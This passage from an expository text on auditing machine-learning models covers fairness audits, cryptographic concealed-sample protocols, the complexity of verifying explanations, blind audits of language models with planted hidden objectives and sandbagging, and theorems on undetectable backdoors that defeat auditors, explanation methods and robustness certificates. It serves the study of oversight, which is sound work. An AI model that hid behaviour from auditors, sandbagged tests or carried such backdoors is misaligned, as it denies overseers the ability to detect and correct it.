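Using several auditors can also make an audit harder to recognise, but then the auditors have to trust one another. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, studied organisations such as hospitals and employers that query a language model with their own cases and share only the totals for each group. In one test with 20 honest auditors, two more secretly working for the owner could make a model with a 23-point gap between groups look fair.

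One remedy for dishonest auditors is to collect auditors' totals in rounds and give less weight to any auditor whose new figures don't fit their earlier ones. This works better than discarding unusual reports, because an honest hospital may have unusual patients. In experiments, very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The method assumes that the owner can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't guard against an owner who recognises the audit.

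### Concealing which answers count

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol that lets the owner know about the audit but hides which of its answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large set of candidates that represents the bank's customers.
2. The bank records a decision for every candidate and sends the auditor a commitment, a code that binds it to those decisions without revealing them.
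3. The auditor secretly draws a random sample of the candidates.
4. She retrieves the bank's decisions on that sample without revealing whom she chose.
5. She measures the approval gap in the sample and compares some of the bank's answers with decisions she has verified independently.

The fourth step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list of 0s with a single 1 at the position she wants. The bank combines this list with its table of decisions without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The researchers measured a lookup time of about a millisecond in a database large enough to hold a million yes-or-no decisions. The bank need not change its model, and the auditor needs no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

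Suppose the bank has a 20-point gap between two groups of equal size, which it can hide by falsifying a tenth of the answers. If it knows which 1,000 answers the auditor will use, it only has to falsify 100. If the 1,000 are a secret sample from 100,000 candidates, it has to falsify 10,000 to close the gap across the whole set.

Now suppose that 50 people, drawn at random from the 100,000, later show the auditor the decisions they really received. In the ordinary audit, only 100 of the 100,000 people have a false answer on record. The chance of finding at least one of them is

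1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%.

In the concealed audit, the auditor can retrieve the bank's recorded answer for each of the 50, and a tenth of all recorded answers are false. The chance is now

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

This large difference depends on where the spot checks fall. If all 50 people spot-checked were among the 1,000 in the ordinary audit, the auditor would also find a false answer in that audit about 99.5% of the time. So concealment helps most when she can't choose whose real decisions she sees, as when customers come forward on their own.

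The published calculations assume the checks are made among the answers the bank gave, and they show a smaller benefit. They cover an owner that wants to hide half of its gap, with a concealed sample drawn from a set twice the sample's size. The table shows the chance of catching the owner with 50 checks.

| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share | Known sample | Concealed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
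| COMPAS, by race | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement comes from the owner's uncertainty about the sample. An owner that knows the sample can falsify just enough answers to pass. If the sample is concealed, the owner has to allow for an unlucky draw. In these calculations it does so by erasing the whole gap, which doubles the share of false answers. Where passing is possible at all, these counts make it likely, but an owner willing to take more risk could falsify fewer answers.

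The gap measured in the sample also has a margin of error of about 6 points with 500 people from each group. The social media figures show that when one group is small, an owner needs so few false answers that even 50 checks rarely find one.

Finally, the bank knows who the candidates are, but not which of them the auditor will choose. If it can tell them apart from its other customers, it can treat the candidates fairly and keep discriminating against everyone else. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design, in which the auditor runs the bank's committed model on encrypted applications and needs no shared list of candidates, but they consider it too slow and restrictive for most audits today.

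## Checking an explanation with full access to the model

An auditor who has the weights of the bank's model can run her test applications without sending them to the bank, so the bank can't recognise them and give false answers. She can run as many tests as she likes and study how the model reaches its decisions.

### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need full access to the model. Without further assumptions, a finite set of queries guarantees nothing about the inputs an auditor has not tried, and her choice of queries limits what she can find. With the weights, she can search more systematically. She can calculate gradients to see which changes to an application would move its score most, then use those changes to look for a decision that contradicts the bank's explanation. She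 can also train the model a little further, which sometimes restores abilities that its developer suppressed but did not remove.

An auditor with the weights can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. An auditor who reads conversations learns only about those conversations. But if no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In practice, the auditor learns only that the classifiers she tried failed. The test would also be less useful for a bank's model, because a classifier might infer an applicant's district from the applicant's branch even if the model doesn't use the district.

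Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access. They point to researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. An auditor might learn from a bank's records that it trained ten models and kept the one with the most convenient explanations, a fact the auditor could not learn from the final weights.

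Owners worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest safeguards used in other fields, such as secure rooms on the owner's premises, as in nuclear inspections, and confidentiality terms, as in financial audits. They also propose interfaces that would let an auditor run any analysis without copying the weights. These interfaces protect the owner's secrets but guard less well against a dishonest owner, because the results would again come from the owner's computers.

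They call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", mainly because auditors and owners may have bad incentives. Access is also insufficient for a mathematical reason.

### When five features settle a decision

Suppose the bank's model uses 100 yes-or-no features, and the bank tells an applicant that her values for five of them were enough to refuse her. If this is true, those five values are a sufficient reason, meaning they fix the decision whatever the other values are. The other 95 features have 2^95 (about 4 × 10^28) possible combinations of values, called completions. A single completion that the model approves refutes the bank's claim, but there are far too many to test one by one.

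*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that the type of model determines whether there is a shortcut. For a decision tree, the auditor follows every branch consistent with the five values and checks that each ends in a refusal. A tree with 1,000 endpoints needs at most 1,000 checks. If the model adds up points and approves anyone who reaches a threshold, she gives each of the other 95 features its most favourable value and adds up the points once. If the total falls short, no completion can reach the threshold.

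For neural networks, the problem is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, but a "yes" answer may not. Here, the proof of a "no" is an approved completion. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. An efficient method for solving it would prove that P = NP, meaning that whenever a solution is quick to check, it is also quick to find. Most computer scientists believe this is false, but nobody has proved it.

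The difficulty arises because neural networks can imitate logic. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

not x = max(0, 1 − x),

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1).

Barceló and colleagues can build a network for any logical formula by combining such neurons. One such network could represent a logic puzzle, such as fitting hundreds of classes into a school timetable, by approving an applicant if and only if her other 95 features encode a solution. The claim that her five features guarantee a refusal is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A check that worked efficiently on every network would therefore efficiently determine whether each such puzzle has a solution.

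The next table gives their results for this question and three related ones. Where an entry lists a complexity class, no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

| Question | Decision tree | Sum of points | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the decision? | efficient | efficient | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features or fewer fix it? | NP-complete | efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
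| Can changing k features or fewer reverse it? | efficient | efficient | NP-complete |
| How many completions does the model approve? | efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that researchers believe are harder than those in NP, and #P contains problems of counting solutions. A short sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is hard to find but easy to check, so a regulator can leave the search to the bank. If the bank uses a neural network instead, the regulator may be unable to check the reason the bank finds.

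### Whether a feature ever matters

The regulator may instead want to know whether the applicant's district can ever change a decision. This means asking whether an incoherent pair exists when the district is the only forbidden feature. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that such questions can be hard to answer even for a model that adds up points. It builds a case in which one feature matters only if the others add up to an exact total.

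Suppose each feature adds a whole number of points, the bank approves anyone with at least 1,000, and living in one district subtracts half a point. Living there changes the decision only for people whose other features add up to exactly 1,000. To find out whether such a person is possible, the auditor has to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem.

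This is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With 99 other features and a threshold of 1,000, the auditor can keep a list of the totals possible so far and update it one feature at a time, which takes about 100,000 steps. A regulator can therefore answer the question for an ordinary points system, even though no known method is efficient for all points systems.

### Circuits inside the network

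An owner can also explain a network by pointing to a circuit, a part of the network that the owner says produces a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same answer with all other neurons switched off as the whole network does. An auditor can check this for one applicant by running both and comparing their answers.

Checking whether a circuit makes the same decisions as the full network for every possible applicant is as hard as checking a sufficient reason. Suppose a network approves people with high incomes, and also anyone whose other features solve a logic puzzle. A circuit with only the neurons that read income makes the same decisions as the network if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

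Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, mostly study how hard it is to find a small sufficient circuit. They prove that the problem is NP-complete if the circuit must suffice for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it must suffice for all inputs. Neither limiting the network's depth nor accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest makes the search efficient.

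One of their results does concern checking an owner's claim that removing up to k neurons from a certain set would not change a decision. Checking this for a single applicant is coNP-complete, but it is feasible if the set is small. A set of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets, so the auditor can try them all.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, which is to find a circuit that gives the right answer for one input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. An auditor can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the decision changes, then putting the last one back. The other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous, and the circuit may fail on the next applicant. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that some popular circuit-finding programs succeed mainly at this easier task, which would help explain why circuits that match a network on test data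 can fail elsewhere.

### What hardness means for a real network

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can check these claims correctly for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to check. If it has only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible applicants, and the auditor can test the network on all of them. For larger networks, she can translate some of these questions into logic problems and give them to standard solvers, which often work well in practice.

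Trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to check than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They prove that finding a short sufficient reason is hard even with one hidden layer, so requiring a bank to use a shallow network would not be enough. A worst-case theorem does not provide a method for building a network that is hard to check, but a dishonest bank could use methods from cryptography to build one.

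The theorems about sufficient reasons concern claims that hold without exception, but testing random completions can still show that exceptions are rare. This may be enough for an auditor to judge whether the explanation fairly describes ordinary decisions, but it is not enough if she is looking for a few deliberately placed exceptions.

Most random completions also describe people who could not exist. Excluding them can make the auditor's task harder. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. If this second model is a neural network, questions such as how few changes would reverse a decision become hard to answer, even when the bank's model is a decision tree.

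### Explanations that come with a proof

A regulator could accept an explanation only if it came with a proof she could check. This would leave the search for a proof to the bank, which knows the model better and can spend longer on it. Some true explanations may have no short proof, so the regulator might also reject explanations from some honest banks.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a very small version of the transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It was meant to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

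They first used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from the weights what procedure a network follows. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to. On average, the attention a number receives grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, so in the list 3, 5, 10, 12, the 12 receives about 92% of the attention.

Each proof consists of a calculation and a mathematical argument. The calculation produces a number from the network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. An auditor can check the argument once and then run the calculation on the weights she has been given. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

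They wrote 102 versions of the calculation. The next table shows four, with the accuracy each one guarantees on average across the 151 networks.

| Calculation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible list | 2^47, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
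| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The second calculation avoids running most of them because the network combines the numbers in a weighted average. If no smaller number can cause an error alone, no mixture of smaller numbers can either, so the calculation only has to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The third calculation treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst case for them, which makes it shorter but weakens the guarantee.

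The second calculation saves more computation as the list gets longer. With ten numbers there would be about 10^18 possible lists, far too many to run, but the computation it needs grows only with the square of the length.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A wrong explanation makes the bound weaker but never false. An owner therefore can't obtain a strong guarantee by submitting a misleading explanation, which is an advantage over measures that score how convincing an explanation is. Gross and colleagues found some sign of this in their networks. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be stronger where the explanation matched the weights more closely, though this accounted for at most 41% of the variation.

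A high accuracy guarantee doesn't rule out harmful behaviour. A network with 95.3% accuracy can be wrong on about 790,000 of the possible lists, and a backdoor might need only a handful. The regulator would do better to ask for a bound on the behaviour that worries her, such as how often a change of district alters a decision. The method can handle any measure she can define formally, but she also has to specify the population of applicants, and the bound is of little use unless it is close to zero.

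### Why the proofs do not yet scale

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. An explanation never describes the weights perfectly, and a proof has to cover the case where the unexplained parts combine in the most harmful way. If 100 unexplained parts each shift the output by 1 unit in a random direction, they typically shift it by about 10 units in total. Without information about those directions, a proof has to allow for a shift of 100 units.

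Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny network. When they simplified several of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. Their network had only one layer and lacked some standard components of large language models.

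They suggest that future work might estimate the typical error instead of proving a limit on the worst-case error. Such an estimate could help an honest developer who wants to understand a model. It is less suitable for an audit, because a dishonest owner could choose weights whose errors do not cancel.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Without such proofs, auditors of large language models have to investigate as best they can. Researchers test how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind exercise with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

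A team can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that carry out audits, so researchers can repeat a test many times.

AuditBench extends this to 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and has been trained not to admit it. The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target model and usually has one additional tool. The audit succeeds if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

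With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the target's activations. Tools that used the target's internals were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

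There is still a case for white-box access despite these figures. An auditor with the weights can always control the raw text that the model continues, which an owner's public interface may not allow. She also knows that the answers come from the model she was given. But the results show that current tools for reading activations add little for this agent. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the agent failed to use it. In one case, the tool pointed to the format of programming problems, which was directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may do better.

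### When the model explains itself falsely

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested a case closer to the bank's, where the explanation of a decision rule was false. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten features, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and others confidently cited a rule based on entirely different features. An AI auditor saw ten decisions from a model, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

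When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attributions improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think those tools mostly detected which features the model processed, while gradients were better at showing which ones affected the decision.

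The gain is small partly because of the limit of ten decisions, although the tools ranked much the same with up to 50. A regulator who holds the weights has no such limit. She could change each feature in thousands of applications and would probably find a rule based on four features without looking inside the model. White-box tools matter more when there are too many features or possible behaviours to test this way.

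An AI's unguarded reasoning can help an auditor. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases in medical decisions. Auditors without white-box tools did much better on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning, and the correlation between this open use and audit success was 0.79. An audit that relies on such admissions will do worse against an owner who has trained the model not to make them.

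Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to behaviours that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows how well they carry over to natural behaviours. This matters less when auditing a dishonest owner, who may well plant the behaviour deliberately.

### Missed behaviour and false alarms

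In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one group prepare models to deceive an audit and another group carry it out. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with access that included activations, they classified one model correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct.

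The result comes from only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't give a general rate of failure. It does show that skilled people with access to a model's internals can fail to do better than chance against a determined opponent. It also shows why a test should include honest models. Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse an innocent owner.

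False alarms can be very common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. With two sets of instructions to the model, the auditor correctly concluded about half the time that nothing was hidden. A third set forbade the model to deny having a goal. With those instructions, the auditor was correct only 8% of the time, and typically reported an invented goal of keeping users engaged.

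Suppose 10 of 100 model owners hide something, and an auditor catches all 10 but also accuses half of the honest owners. Then 45 of her 55 accusations are false.

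## Hidden behaviour that no efficient auditor can rule out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor from every efficient auditor who has only black-box access, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. For two simple kinds of network, the developer can hide one even from efficient auditors who have all the weights. The auditing teams that missed planted behaviour might have found it with better tools or more time, but those improvements would not expose every backdoor.

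In the paper's example, a bank hires a vendor to train its loan model, then tests the model on past applications that the vendor has never seen and finds it as accurate as promised. But the vendor has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The vendor sells this service to people the bank would otherwise refuse. Here the vendor is the model owner and the bank is the auditor, but a regulator who examined the same model would have the same difficulty finding the hidden behaviour.

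### A trillion random tests

Suppose the model misbehaves on a share p = 2^(−128) of all inputs, or about 3 × 10^(−39). The exponent comes from cryptography, where keys are commonly 128 bits long. The chance that n random tests find behaviour this rare is at most np, which for a trillion tests is about 3 × 10^(−27). An auditor who had run a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding it.

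Instead of testing at random, an auditor can choose each input based on the earlier answers, or study the weights. To show that none of this would help, Goldwasser and colleagues first had to define what it means to detect a backdoor.

### Distinguishers and their advantage

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two efficient procedures. The first trains a model h and produces a key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which the model makes the opposite decision:

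h(x′) = −h(x), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

Approvals count as +1 and refusals as −1, and γ limits the size of the change. The definition compares this model with a clean model, one that an honest developer would get from a specified training procedure.

A distinguisher is any procedure that examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

| P("backdoored" given a backdoored model) − P("backdoored" given a clean model) |.

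A test that flags 70% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.2. A test that flags every model catches all the backdoored ones, but its advantage is zero. If half of all models have backdoors, a test that flags backdoored models more often than clean ones is right with probability 1/2 plus half its advantage. The first test would therefore be right 60% of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. The developer chooses a security parameter n, which works like the length of a key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

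This standard is strict because small advantages add up. Suppose a vendor has supplied many models, either all clean or all backdoored, and a test flags 51% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. With about 27,000 models, the auditor could tell with 95% confidence whether they were clean or backdoored. A negligible advantage stays negligible over any polynomial number of models. The definition doesn't require the advantage to be exactly zero, because an auditor could always guess the key.

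Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vendors plant undetectable backdoors, and that an efficient test flags 30% of clean models. The test must also flag about 30% of backdoored models, so it flags 270 honest vendors and about 30 dishonest ones. About one in ten flagged vendors is dishonest, the same proportion as among all vendors.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two main versions:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the definition holds for distinguishers with black-box access, however cleverly they choose their inputs.
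- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the definition holds even for distinguishers with white-box access.

Both versions limit what a backdoor can do. An auditor with enough applicants' records can efficiently measure a model's accuracy and its approval gap. If either differed noticeably between backdoored and clean models, the auditor could use that measurement to tell them apart. A vendor therefore can't use an undetectable backdoor to hide a 20-point gap among ordinary applicants when honest training would have produced no gap.

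Or Zamir, one of the four researchers, says in *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* that a developer can make a model "biased in a way that is completely undetectable". This is true if the bias comes from who gets the key. For example, a vendor could offer its service only to people from the northern district. If many of them used it, a gap would appear in the bank's real decisions, but an auditor testing the model on ordinary applications would find nothing to explain it.

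### The black-box theorem

The first theorem states that if one-way functions exist, a developer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model, whatever its training procedure. This includes neural networks, decision trees and points-based scores.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but most of cryptography would be impossible without them.

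The theorem also limits auditors who have the model's full description. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original clean model make different decisions. Finding one efficiently would break a cryptographic scheme that is secure as long as one-way functions exist. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor in the model's description, so an auditor with the weights may be able to detect it.

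The number of bits in the input must also be larger than the security parameter. If the input has only 20 yes-or-no features, a developer can't hide anything, because an auditor can try every possible applicant.

### The white-box theorems

The second group of theorems assumes that the auditor has the architecture, the weights and the training data. These theorems apply to two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer between input and output. In both, the developer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never trains them.

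The first kind uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a fast approximation to an older type of model. Each hidden neuron computes a random weighted sum of the applicant's features and outputs the cosine of the result. With m neurons, the decision is the sign of

Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to m. The numbers g_i and b_i are random, and the developer trains only the output weights w_i.

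The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The first problem is to decide whether the shortest distance between two grid points is below some length or several times greater than that length. This is easy in two dimensions but can be very hard in hundreds, because a grid is usually described by long, slanting steps that give little hint of the short ones. The second problem is to find a full set of short steps that point in independent directions.

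The second kind is the random ReLU network. Each hidden neuron outputs a randomly weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, and the model approves an applicant if the average output exceeds a threshold. This theorem assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. In the version used here, the task is to decide whether a table of numbers is pure noise or varies slightly more along one direction that involves only a few of the columns.

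Sparse PCA is hard if another problem, planted clique, is hard. Imagine 10,000 people, where each pair knows each other with probability one half. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 20 members. Suppose someone secretly introduces 40 people to one another. An investigator who found this group would know it was no accident, but the known efficient methods work reliably only on groups of around 100 or more, 100 being the square root of 10,000. She could find the group by checking every possible set of 40 people, but that would take far too long. The white-box theorems likewise apply only to efficient auditors, since an auditor with unlimited time could search for the key.

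| | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Problem assumed to be hard | lattice problems, for quantum computers | planted clique, which makes sparse PCA hard |
| Which instances must be hard | the worst ones | typical ones |
| Decisions the key can reverse | approvals and refusals | refusals only |

The theorem for random Fourier features is the stronger of the two, and Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof for ReLU networks. Even the stronger theorem excludes applications on which the model is almost undecided.

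Altering fewer features makes the change to an application less conspicuous but weakens the backdoor's protection. If an application has d features, the key for a random Fourier network alters at most d^(1/c) of them, where the developer can choose any whole number c. The number of altered features is also the dimension of the lattice problem that protects the backdoor. With 10,000 features and c = 2, the key alters up to 100 features and the lattice has about 100 dimensions. With c = 4, the key alters up to 10 features, and lattice problems in 10 dimensions are easy to solve. A loan model with 20 features is therefore too small for this theorem to protect a backdoor in it.

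Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. Their theorems support this for every type of model when the auditor has only black-box access, but only for these two kinds of network when the auditor has the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the second result is limited to networks with one hidden layer, a restriction that later work has tried to lift.

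### Turning an auditor into a problem-solver

The proof for random Fourier features is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could do one task could also do another. Suppose an auditor has an efficient test that flags 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones. A mathematician could use her test as follows:

1. The mathematician receives a batch of numbers. They are either pure random noise or numbers that look like noise but contain a certain hidden pattern. He wants to know which.
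2. He uses them as the random weights of a hidden layer and carries out the rest of the training honestly, on any data he likes.
3. If the numbers were noise, he has a clean network. If they contained the pattern, he has a backdoored one.
4. He runs the auditor's test on the network. If the answer is "backdoored", he concludes that the numbers contained the pattern.

He reaches that conclusion 60% of the time when there is a pattern and 50% of the time when there isn't, so his advantage of 0.1 is the same as the auditor's. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that anyone who can distinguish these two kinds of numbers can solve the lattice problems efficiently with a quantum computer. So if the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, the auditor's test can't exist.

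The reduction applies to any efficient test, whether it is a statistical formula, a program that traces circuits, or an AI agent that reads activations. Michael Kim, who co-wrote the proof, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the limit applies to detection strategies that exist now and "even ones that could be developed in the future". In earlier research on backdoors, one group would publish a detector and another would find a way past it. A reduction rules out every efficient detector for the networks it covers, provided the assumption it rests on is true.

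For the theorem to hold, the lattice assumption only has to be true of some lattices. An auditor's test that did even slightly better than chance on randomly generated networks could be turned into a method that works on every lattice, including the hardest. The planted clique assumption, by contrast, concerns typical random cases, so a method that solved most of them would refute it.

Some backdoors can still be detected. The behaviours planted in AuditBench had no cryptographic protection, and the AI agent often found them. Goldwasser and colleagues think a developer who plants a backdoor by corrupting the training data will probably leave traces that existing methods can find.

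### How safe the assumptions are in late 2026

Beliefs about which problems are hard can turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler proof that followed a month later. The backdoor theorems don't depend on this hypothesis. They assume that their problems have no polynomial-time solution, and a method can be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial.

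The news about lattices bears more directly on the white-box theorem. In November 2026, Anthropic released a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose grids follow an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack takes on the order of n^(log n) steps in the simplest case, which still grows faster than any polynomial. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who also helped prove the backdoor theorems, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

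The theorem for random Fourier features assumes only that problems on general lattices are hard, and an attack on structured lattices doesn't refute that assumption. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG judges that other results in the same release strengthen the case for the security of those systems. The assumption is therefore somewhat better supported than before.

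The black-box theorem is harder still to overturn, because someone would have to show that no one-way function exists. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Anthropic and OpenAI have also made unpublished discoveries that led to official warnings about encryption now in use. But breaking a particular encryption system would not refute the theorem, since a developer needs only one function that is hard to reverse.

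### Why explanations fail too

An auditor might hope that a good explanation would expose a backdoor that testing missed. Let E be any procedure that takes a model and produces an explanation, and let J be any procedure that reads the explanation and answers "backdoored" or "clean". If both are efficient and neither uses the key, then running one after the other is also an efficient procedure that examines a model and gives an answer. The combination is a distinguisher, so for an undetectable backdoor

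| P(J(E(h)) = "backdoored" given h backdoored) − P(J(E(h)) = "backdoored" given h clean) |

is negligible.

Suppose the bank runs LIME on 10,000 applications and has an AI model check the attributions for anything odd. This takes perhaps fifty million queries, which is feasible, so the theorem applies. The AI model will flag a clean model about as often as a backdoored one. A better measure of explanation quality wouldn't help, because it would be another choice of J.

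Whether an explanation method can reveal an undetectable backdoor depends on the access it needs. LIME and the versions of SHAP that estimate Shapley values by sampling need only black-box access, so they fail to reveal a black-box undetectable backdoor in any type of model. Methods that examine gradients, activations or circuits need access to the weights. Under the theorems, these methods also fail for the two kinds of random network, but they might still reveal a backdoor in another model.

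The explanations may describe ordinary decisions well but miss a backdoor. Suppose the vendor's model refuses a loan applicant, and an honest method for producing counterfactual explanations reports that the smallest change that would have got her the loan is 10,000 euros more income. If the model has a backdoor, a tiny change to the amount she requested would also have worked, as it would have for everyone else the model refused. The report is then false, but no efficient method could have corrected it unless a change that small would also have worked on a clean model.

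This argument assumes that the auditor chooses her inputs without the key. If one of the vendor's customers has already submitted an altered application, the bank may have it on file, and an explanation of that decision could look strange despite the theorem. The bank would still need a reason to pick that application out from thousands of others.

### Why robustness certificates fail

A model is robust if no small change to an input reverses its decision. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example, and ordinary networks often have them even when nobody planted them. A bank worried about backdoors might demand a certificate of robustness, because every backdoor depends on small changes that reverse decisions.

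If a training procedure has an undetectable backdoor, an efficient certifier of robustness must either approve backdoored models or reject almost all honestly trained ones. Suppose that honest training always produces robust models and that the certifier approves 80% of them. It must also approve about 80% of the backdoored models, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two kinds apart. All those approvals would be wrong, since anyone with the key can reverse a backdoored model's decisions by making small changes to the input. A certifier that never wrongly approves a model would approve no backdoored models, so it could approve only a negligible share of the honest ones.

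Goldwasser and colleagues extend this reasoning to any robust training method anyone might invent. Their black-box theorem supports the extension for certifiers that only query the model. For models outside the two kinds of random network, a certifier that reads the weights could still approve honest models and withhold approval from backdoored ones.

No useful model is robust to changes of every size. In d dimensions, a random input is likely to be within about √d of one that gets the opposite decision. The altered inputs in the theorems can be much closer than that, at distances where a certificate could have been informative. The argument doesn't apply to smoothing, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered inputs, because smoothing changes the model instead of certifying it.

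### Detecting, finding an example and removing

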